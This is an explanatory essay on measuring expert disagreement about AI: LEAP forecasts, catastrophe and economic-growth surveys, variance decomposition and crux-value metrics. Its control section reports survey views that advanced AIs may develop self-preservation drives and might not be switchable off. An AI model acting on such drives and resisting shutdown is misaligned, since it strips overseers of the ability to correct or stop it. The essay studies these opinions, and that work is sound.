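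The AI Futures Project's 2027 and LEAP's 2050 are dates for different events, so the 23-year gap between them is not all disagreement. The AI Futures Project is dating when a company has such a system, whereas LEAP's panellists are dating when most of them agree that an affordable one is on sale. LEAP's experts also answered six months before METR published its estimate, and six people who work together and read one report can change their minds faster than a panel of hundreds. Some of the gap will be real disagreement, because few of LEAP's experts would have given high odds to 2027 in May. Nobody knows how much would remain if both groups dated the same event with the same evidence, and the only way to find out is to ask the panel again.

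### A question about the panel, reported as a question about the world

Murphy and colleagues misdescribed LEAP's best-known timing result when they first released it in November 2025. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues instead reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of one closest to the slow scenario.

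A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose that Esther, an invented panellist, thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Farid thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, but he has less faith in his colleagues. He expects only 50% to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 5% if it doesn't. Their best estimates of the average vote are

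$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.23 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.23.$$

Both would answer 23%, although Farid gives rapid progress four times the probability Esther does. Their answers match because LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes each person's average the best answer. If it penalised the size of the error instead, Esther should say 15% and Farid 5%, because those are the shares each thinks most likely.

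After readers noticed the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't establish what people meant by their answers. The question was more than three pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving his own probability instead of predicting how the panel would vote. The 23% probably mixes answers to two or three different questions.

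The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still be arguing in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. But each forecast then combines a panellist's belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Separate questions would fix this. Panellists could first give their own probability for each scenario and then predict the vote, though the institute could score only the second answer. Asking how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid would show how far panellists trust their colleagues. It would also help to have a few people explain in their own words what their number means before the survey goes out.

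Some critics also complained that the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which left no suitable option for respondents who expected less progress. Those respondents would have to choose "slow" as the nearest match, which would make them look more optimistic about AI's capabilities than they were.

LEAP's AGI question has a milder version of the problem. Panellists do give a probability, but the event is a majority vote recognising AGI. A panellist who is sure that AGI will exist by 2045 might still give an 80% chance of recognition by 2100 if she thinks some of her colleagues will never agree that it exists.

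### Benefit and harm

In Wave 8, the institute asked directly whether AI's effects on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. It also asked how AI would affect particular human abilities.

| Share who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat or very positive overall impact | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People to become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
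| People to become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters expect AI to have a slightly smaller impact than experts do, but a larger share of them expect the impact to be positive. This is decent evidence that views on the size of AI's impact can vary separately from views on whether it will be good or bad. The table also shows that someone can view AI favourably overall and still expect serious harm. The first and third shares for experts add up to 125.9%, so if the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must expect AI to be both good for the country and bad for relationships.

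Two later waves covered harms and benefits in more detail. In both, panellists forecast what would happen if progress were slow, with AI a capable assistant by 2030, and if it were rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The figures on harm below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and those on benefits from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

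| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

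A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that, without either assumption about progress, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Estimates are far higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who also counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach that level within five years.

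Rapid progress raises the median forecasts of both benefit and harm, but this doesn't prove that the same people expect more of both. Here are three invented panellists whose medians match the real ones for 2100:

| | Risk of catastrophe, slow → rapid | Life expectancy, slow → rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1% → 1% | 85 → 95 |
| Hugo | 2% → 10% | 80 → 80 |
| Iris | 12% → 12% | 96 → 96 |
| **Median** | **2% → 10%** | **85 → 95** |

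Gita thinks rapid progress brings only benefits, Hugo thinks it brings only harms, and Iris thinks it makes no difference. Nobody expects both more benefits and more harms, though the medians make it look as if everyone does.

The real panel is unlikely to be this divided. In their written explanations for Wave 9, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases risk because it gives society less time to adapt. Optimists presumably expect more benefit from it too, so many people probably expect more of both. The institute's summaries of the two waves can't confirm this because they give only group results. The institute would need to match each person's answers across the waves and calculate how much rapid progress changes that person's forecasts of harm and of benefit. It could then check whether the people who expect the most extra harm also expect the most extra benefit.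 If they do, a belief about how powerful AI will become might explain both, in which case much of the apparent disagreement about benefit or harm would be about the size of AI's effects.

The conditional forecasts could also test whether timing explains the disagreement. Two experts who differed only about how fast AI will progress should agree about the rapid scenario and about the slow one. If their forecasts for either scenario still differed, speed could not be the only cause of their disagreement. The test requires the spread of the panel's answers within each scenario as well as the medians.

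Whether rapid progress counts as good also depends on the measure. The median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Yet panellists expected people's average rating of their own lives, on a worldwide scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. No group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Many pointed out that the rating had hardly responded to the 2008 financial crisis or to COVID-19, and some thought that the wealth from AI would not reach most people or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. Two people could accept all these forecasts and still disagree about whether rapid progress would be a benefit on balance, if one gave more weight to growth and the other to how people rate their lives.

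### Control

The LEAP question closest to control so far is whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. In June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. These forecasts are about whether governments will act, so they provide little evidence about whether that action would work or whether engineers could correct a misbehaving system.

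Views on control also affected the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any AI-related event could kill 10% of humanity, while others were less confident of this. People can therefore disagree about how much harm AI will do because they disagree about how well societies respond to warnings.

Field asked AI experts about control more directly, by having them rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from the most common objections and counterarguments in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The four below are the most relevant to whether AI is a controllable tool.

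| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

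The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation drives. They disagree most about whether people could switch an advanced AI off and how large the risk is. Many academics seem to accept that such an AI might try to keep itself running but doubt that it would succeed. "Control" therefore covers at least two questions: what AI systems will try to do, and whether people can stop them.

Field grouped views into "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" using correlations between answers like these. People with the "tool" beliefs also tended to want companies to build AGI sooner. The groupings don't represent two separate camps, though. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Academics' averages on all four statements are close to the middle of the scale. Some experts must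 also hold beliefs from both sides, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated.

Field also measured how well the experts knew the main concepts of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea, which Thorstad disputes, that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to seek power. The detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, the figures were 23% and 58%. Field's abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence.

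Experts who knew these concepts tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The opposite explanation fits the numbers equally well, because people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three that warned about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed, and the differences between passages were too small to be statistically reliable. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of familiarity might do, but it should have had some effect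 if lack of exposure were the main cause of scepticism.

The sample limits all of these results. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and few replied. Those with strong feelings about AI safety, in either direction, may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, about ten people at most, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average of 1.29 on the off switch is therefore weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

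### What kinds of claims divide optimists and pessimists?

Ratings show where people disagree but not why. In an analysis first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues looked for the reasons in transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded over eight years. Two language models independently broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises, and a third combined the results. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, listed the pairs of claims that couldn't both be true, and marked some of these conflicts as roots, meaning that settling them would make the others disappear.

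For existential risk, 40% of the roots of disagreement were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were current facts, and 11% were values. For jobs, 48% were forecasts, 38% were causal claims, and 7% were values. So "causal, not moral" is a fair summary for existential risk, while the disagreement about jobs is more about whether history will repeat itself. When guests talked about human relationships, values made up about a third of all conflicts. That figure comes from only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, too few to show reliably that values cause more conflict there than their share of the discussion would predict.

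Current facts made up 39% of the premises in guests' arguments about existential risk, but half that share of the roots of their disagreements. A moderator who corrected both sides' facts would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

The speakers' reasons resemble Field's two outlooks. The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists more often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because people design it and it doesn't evolve. The similarity between the survey's and the podcast's divisions is encouraging, but the two aren't fully independent because Field's statements and the guests' arguments come from the same public debate.

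The podcast is an unusual sample of expert opinion because a single host chooses the guests, some of whom are not AI experts, and the guests know that a large audience is listening. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the guests said, which may differ from why they believe it. The guests left many premises unstated, so the models had to fill in 42.5% of the value premises and at least one premise behind about three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But checking whether a premise fits an argument is easier than judging which premise a disagreement depends on, and value conflicts that guests never voiced are the easiest to miss. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method includes unstated values, and that a separate project in which opposing experts talked for months also found little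 moral conflict.

If they are right, evidence could in principle resolve most of the disagreement about existential risk, but it may not arrive in time to be useful. For example, whether people could permanently control a superintelligent system is a causal question, but nobody can test the answer directly until such a system exists.

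## Do economists disagree about AI progress or about its effects?

Economic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about superintelligence because governments publish figures for growth and employment. But experts still disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published estimates. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise annual productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points. The highest, from a model built by the research group Epoch AI, is that the world economy will be growing 30% a year by 2035.

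One explanation is that forecasters have similar ideas about how fast businesses adopt new tools and how well machines can replace people, but different ideas about what AI will soon be able to do. Cunningham wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote this claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and then dispute it. Some published estimates fit the explanation. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose main scenario has growth of 18% a year, assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years.

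Other estimates fit it less well. Acemoglu gets 4.6% by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%) by the share of those that firms will find profitable to automate within a decade (23%), and the second number depends largely on costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. People who build models also don't always believe their assumptions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, doesn't expect growth to average 30% in the United States over the next decade.

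Karger and colleagues ran a better test by asking the same people about both AI progress and its effects. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects. Of the four parts, Cunningham traces the disagreement to timing, while Karger's team traces it to magnitude.

### A survey about both questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 like LEAP's, but this time they gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn.

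| State of AI at the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast for annual US growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI can handle half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate: AI can handle almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% | 3.3% |
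| No assumption | | 2.5% |

For the late 2040s, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year with no assumption about AI progress and 3.5% if progress was rapid. The faster growth would make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. But the United States grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so even growth in the rapid scenario would be within past experience.

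In their written explanations, economists' most common reason for expecting so little from such capable machines was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to stress scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh these obstacles.

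### Dividing the variance into four

To compare the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues first combined all the economists' forecasts into one spread of possible outcomes. You could produce such a spread by picking a scenario at random, using the economists' average probabilities, and then picking an economist, with better odds for those who think that scenario likely. You would then draw a growth figure from that economist's forecast for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a pool of figures that reflects each economist's uncertainty and the disagreements among them.

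The variance of the pool is the average squared distance of its figures from their mean. Call the growth figure $Y$, the scenario $R$ and the chosen forecaster $I$, and write $E$ for a mean and $V$ for a variance. The law of total variance divides the spread in two:

$$V(Y) = E[V(Y \mid R)] + V(E[Y \mid R]).$$

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' means. The law holds because each figure's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its own scenario's mean plus that mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the figures gives the two terms plus a cross-term, which is zero because the figures' distances from their scenario's mean average to zero within each scenario.

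The same law then divides the spread within each scenario by forecaster:

$$E[V(Y \mid R)] = E[V(Y \mid R, I)] + E[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)].$$

It also divides the spread between scenarios. Writing $m_R$ for the pooled mean in scenario $R$,

$$V(m_R) = E[V(m_R \mid I)] + V(E[m_R \mid I]).$$

This gives four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Within scenario, within forecaster: $E[V(Y \mid R, I)]$ | How unsure each person would be about growth even if they knew the scenario |
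| Within scenario, between forecasters: $E[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)]$ | How much people's central forecasts differ for the same scenario, or disagreement about effects |
| Between scenarios, within forecaster: $E[V(m_R \mid I)]$ | How unsure each person is about which scenario will happen |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters: $V(E[m_R \mid I])$ | How much people's scenario probabilities differ, or disagreement about progress |

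The last two terms also depend on how far apart the scenarios' means are. If every scenario led to the same growth, both would be zero, however much people disagreed about AI.

The study illustrates the method with two made-up forecasters, and merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one:

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
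| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points for rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise. Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Because A thinks it four times as likely as B does, A gets 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario, whose pooled mean is therefore 7.6%. B gets 60% of the weight otherwise, and that pooled mean is 2.24%. The four terms are:

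- Uncertainty within a scenario: $0.25 \times 0.9^2 + 0.75 \times 0.6^2 = 0.47$
- Disagreement about effects: $0.25\,[0.8 \times 0.4^2 + 0.2 \times 1.6^2] + 0.75\,[0.4 \times 0.24^2 + 0.6 \times 0.16^2] = 0.19$
- Uncertainty about the scenario: $(7.6 - 2.24)^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}[0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9] = 4.74$
- Disagreement about progress: $(7.6 - 2.24)^2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.65$

In the last line, 0.15 is how far each forecaster's probability is from the 25% average. The total is 6.05, so the shares are 7.8%, 3.1%, 78% and 11%. Most of the variance (78%) comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Over three-quarters of the disagreement is about progress, so Cunningham would be right about these two forecasters.

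### What the real economists disagreed about

The economists' actual forecasts gave a very different result.

| Share of total variance | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
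| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In every row, disagreement about effects is over 50 times as large as disagreement about progress, and individual uncertainty is larger than both. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Disagreement about effects reached 61.7% for AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050.

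Nearly all of the 5.2% variance between scenarios is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 0.3% is disagreement. A thread announcing the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), gave the 5.2% figure but attributed it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

Simpler comparisons also suggest that disagreement about AI's effects matters more than disagreement about its progress. When asked to assume rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less in the late 2040s, and another quarter expected 10% or more. Different odds of rapid progress can't explain that gap. When economists forecast growth for 2030 without assuming anything about AI, the median was 2.6% among those who gave rapid progress above-median odds and 2.2% among the rest.

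Some economists seem to think AI will replace a lot of human work and make the economy grow much faster, while others doubt both. Among economists who expected rapid AI progress to raise economic growth to at least 5% by 2030, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 46.6%. Among the others, it was 58%.

Economists and the public made similar growth forecasts, but only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists thought the guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. These forecasts evidently don't determine which policies people want, and some of the difference in support probably comes from what they value.

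### Why disagreement about progress counts for so little

Economists disagree about AI progress. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ran from 17% to 60%, and for the rapid scenario from 7% to 20%. This disagreement accounts for little of the variance in their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario.

The published variances imply that the pooled means for rapid progress and for the merged slow and moderate scenarios were about one percentage point apart, and that economists' probabilities for rapid progress had a standard deviation of around 8 percentage points. Disagreement about progress then contributes roughly $0.08^2 \times 1^2 = 0.0064$ to a total variance of 2.23, or 0.3%.

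The contribution from disagreement about progress grows with the square of the gap between the means. Disagreement about effects contributes about 0.36. If the means were ten points apart and nothing else changed, disagreement about progress would contribute about 0.64, nearly twice as much. The two would be equal at a gap of seven or eight points. This isn't a prediction, because economists who expected such large effects would probably also disagree more about them. But the finding that economists disagree about effects rather than progress depends on their shared belief that even rapid AI progress would change growth only modestly. If that belief is wrong, the question of how fast AI will progress matters more than the 0.3% suggests.

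The result may not carry over to other outcomes either. Karger and colleagues studied the economy and didn't measure disagreement about extinction. Suppose everyone on a panel agreed that AI could cause extinction only after rapid progress, and that the chance would then be 20%. Any disagreement about extinction would come entirely from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Members of a real panel would disagree about both probabilities, and researchers would need that panel's own answers to tell which disagreement mattered more.

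### What gets counted as an effect

The term for disagreement about effects includes every difference between people's central forecasts for the same scenario, and some of these differences have nothing to do with AI. Two economists who agree completely about AI could forecast different growth because they expect different levels of immigration, and the method would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Of the 16.1% for growth in 2030, 10.5 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios and only 5.6 from the rapid one. For participation in 2050, 32.2 of the 39.7 points come from the merged scenarios. The moderate scenario does describe impressive AI, but that does not justify attributing the whole term to what Karger and colleagues call the effects of highly capable systems. Asking each person to forecast growth with no further AI progress would help remove disagreements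 that have other causes.

Merging the scenarios also hides some disagreement about progress. An economist who is nearly sure of slow progress and another who is nearly sure of moderate progress will expect different growth in the merged scenario, and the method counts that difference as disagreement about effects. The researchers had little choice, because they had only a middle forecast for slow and moderate progress, whereas they had asked for low, middle and high forecasts for rapid progress and for the case with no assumption about progress. The error is probably small for growth in 2030. The median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that separating the two scenarios would move only 1% or 2% of the total variance from effects to progress, leaving effects with a clearly larger share.

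Each scenario also bundles research, coding, creative work and robotics. Two people who assume rapid progress could imagine AI with different abilities, or one could imagine AI that barely fits the scenario while the other imagines something far better. Karger and colleagues accept that this would make some disagreement about progress look like disagreement about effects, but reply that the written explanations were fairly consistent. People who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is reasonable evidence against widespread confusion, though people may not have written down everything they imagined.

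A bigger problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the forecasts for 2050 concern an economy that will have had two more decades of AI progress. Suppose two economists, Kavita and Leo, give the 2030 scenarios the same odds. They also agree that participation will be 40% in 2050 if AI can do most jobs by then, and 60% if it can't. Whichever scenario occurs, Kavita thinks such AI is 80% likely by 2050 and Leo thinks it is 20% likely. Kavita therefore expects participation of 44% and Leo expects 56%. They disagree only about AI progress, but the method would classify the entire gap as disagreement about effects.

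A superforecaster who took the survey makes a similar point in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). They expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario made little difference to their forecast for 2050. They also question whether AI progress and its spread through the economy are separate over ten years or more. Very capable AI could start companies staffed mostly by AI, which wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to change. If so, people who disagree about how fast AI will spread may really disagree about how capable it will be.

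The forecasts for 2030 have the opposite problem. They cover growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI in December 2030, almost a year later. Even AI that surpassed people at most tasks by then could have had little effect on average growth over those five years. The growth forecasts may therefore be similar across scenarios partly because of the choice of dates. For the later forecasts, a fairer test would be to ask people how capable AI will be in 2045, and then what growth would follow.

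### Answers that can't all be true

Because the survey didn't ask for a range of outcomes under slow or moderate progress, the researchers had to calculate one for each person. If someone gives rapid progress a probability $p$, the law of total variance says that

$$V_{\text{overall}} = p\,V_{\text{rapid}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}} + p(1-p)\,d^2,$$

where $d$ is the difference between that person's mean forecasts for rapid progress and for the other scenarios. Everything except the variance for the other scenarios can be worked out from the person's answers.

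Sometimes the solution is impossible. Suppose Jonas gives rapid progress a 50% chance. His standard deviation for growth is 3 points if rapid progress happens, but only 2 points overall. His overall variance is therefore 4, but the rapid scenario alone contributes $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$, so the variance for the other scenarios would have to be negative. Jonas may not have thought his answers through, or the curve the researchers fitted to his three numbers may poorly match what he believes.

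Karger and colleagues removed impossible answers before dividing the variance. They report in the main text that this affected 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, but their detailed table shows 6% to 16%. For the public, it affected up to 42%. People who give rapid progress a high probability are more likely to produce an impossible answer, so removing these answers could make the panel look more united about progress than it is. This bias is probably modest for economists' growth forecasts for 2030, since only 7% of those were removed, according to the table.

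The researchers also counted any growth forecast above 10% as exactly 10%, so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. This makes sense for describing typical economists, but it hides how far the most extreme forecasters are from everyone else.

### Whose disagreement is it?

The two sides of the dispute have studied different groups. Cunningham's list covers both ends of the debate, from Acemoglu to Epoch, while the survey drew on a narrower range of opinion. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 121 are in the final sample, and two of its 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The median probability of rapid progress was twice as high among economists in LEAP as among the survey's economists, though the two groups forecast similar growth.

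The superforecaster behind the Bayesian Investor post gave rapid progress a 49% chance in LEAP's version of the survey and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The post suggests that people at AI companies who expect the largest effects may have been too busy to take part. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios and sample may miss the most extreme views about progress, and suggest that the historical graphs shown beside the questions may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates. The survey also showed respondents an earlier panel's expectations about the scenarios, which could have made their probabilities more alike.

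Both sides could therefore be right about the people they studied. Most of the economists in the survey would still disagree about growth even if they agreed on how capable AI will be in 2030. People who expect 30% growth and people who expect almost none probably also disagree about how capable AI will become, but a survey with few people at either extreme can't show how much this explains the difference in their growth forecasts.

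Many economists have since said publicly that AI could have very large effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. In the text, which Axios published in full, the signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Korinek, one of the organisers, said it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next, which fits the survey's finding that individual uncertainty outweighs disagreement. But the statement gives no probabilities, so an economist who thinks rapid progress is 14% likely could sign it as readily as one who thinks it is nearly certain.

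## How is a crux found, and how is its importance measured?

Two people who learn that they disagree mainly about control still don't know what to investigate. Control covers hundreds of narrower questions, and the answers to most of them would change neither forecast. Cruxes are the few questions whose answers would change at least one forecast. An answer can change one person's forecast without bringing it closer to the other's, so the Forecasting Research Institute measures a crux's importance in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the gap between two people's forecasts should narrow, on average, once both know the answer.

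### Value of information

To calculate VOI, researchers ask each person for three probabilities: that the main event will happen, that the answer to the crux will be yes, and that the main event will happen if the answer is yes. For two more invented forecasters, Maya and Nils, the main event is an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the crux is whether, by 2035, an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 1,000 people.

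| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Current forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 40% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Nils | 10% | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.12% |

A consistent person's current forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is. For Maya, 40% of 35% plus 60% of 10% makes 20%. Researchers can therefore work out the forecast for "no" from the current forecast, the forecast for "yes" and the probability of "yes". The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Nils's current forecast is 0.12%, so he can't consistently give himself more than a 12% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 12% of 1% is already 0.12%.

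Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report on a Forecasting Research Institute project in which forecasters worried about AI and sceptical ones discussed the risk for eight weeks. The researchers base VOI on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

$$K(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

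Suppose a scoring rule gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they put on what actually happened. If $p$ is the right probability, $K(p,q)$ is how much better $p$ will score than $q$ on average. Writing $U$ for the catastrophe, $c$ for a yes and $\neg c$ for a no,

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(c)\,K\big(P(U\mid c),\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,K\big(P(U\mid \neg c),\,P(U)\big).$$

Every probability in the formula, including the chance of a yes, is the person's own estimate. With base-2 logarithms, Maya's VOI is $0.4 \times 0.088 + 0.6 \times 0.053 = 0.067$ bits, while Nils's is only 0.0032 bits.

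Nils has a low VOI mainly because he is already almost certain. To allow for this, the institute divides each person's VOI by its maximum, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That maximum is 0.72 bits for Maya and 0.013 bits for Nils, so the crux offers Maya 9% of what she could learn and Nils 24%. The same calculation quantifies the difference between Chloe and David, who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Finding out whether a very powerful AI will arrive this century is worth 7% of the maximum to Chloe and 57% to David.

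Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the undivided measure, $K$, is nearly nine times as large for the second rise. Dividing $K$ by its maximum reverses the order, so the resulting percentages are the better guide when sceptics and worriers rate the same question.

A dramatic event can have no VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the data behind that report, includes a forecaster with the alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would drive many of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her forecast of the risk if this happened was still 3%, so the question's VOI for her was zero.

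An event can also have high VOI without causing or preventing a catastrophe. If the US government passed strict AI laws, they might reduce the risk, but they might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force politicians to act. Someone whose forecast of catastrophe would rise after such laws passed might still support them. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most of their participants took such signals into account, so we can't tell from their answers which policies would help.

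### Value of discrimination

Maya and Nils are 19.9 percentage points apart. If the answer to the crux question is yes, they will be 33.9 points apart, and if it is no, they will be 10 points apart. Whether the crux should bring them closer depends on how likely a yes is, which they also disagree about.

| Whose chance of yes | Chance of yes | Expected gap after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's | 40% | 19.6 points |
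| Nils's | 10% | 12.4 points |
| A compromise | 21% | 15.1 points |

Resolving the crux should close over a third of the gap by Nils's odds, but very little of it by Maya's. A consistent person's forecast already takes the possible answers into account, so each of them expects only the other's forecast to change on average. Maya expects her average forecast to stay at 20% while Nils's rises from 0.12% to 0.45%. Nils expects to stay at 0.12% on average while Maya falls to 12.5%.

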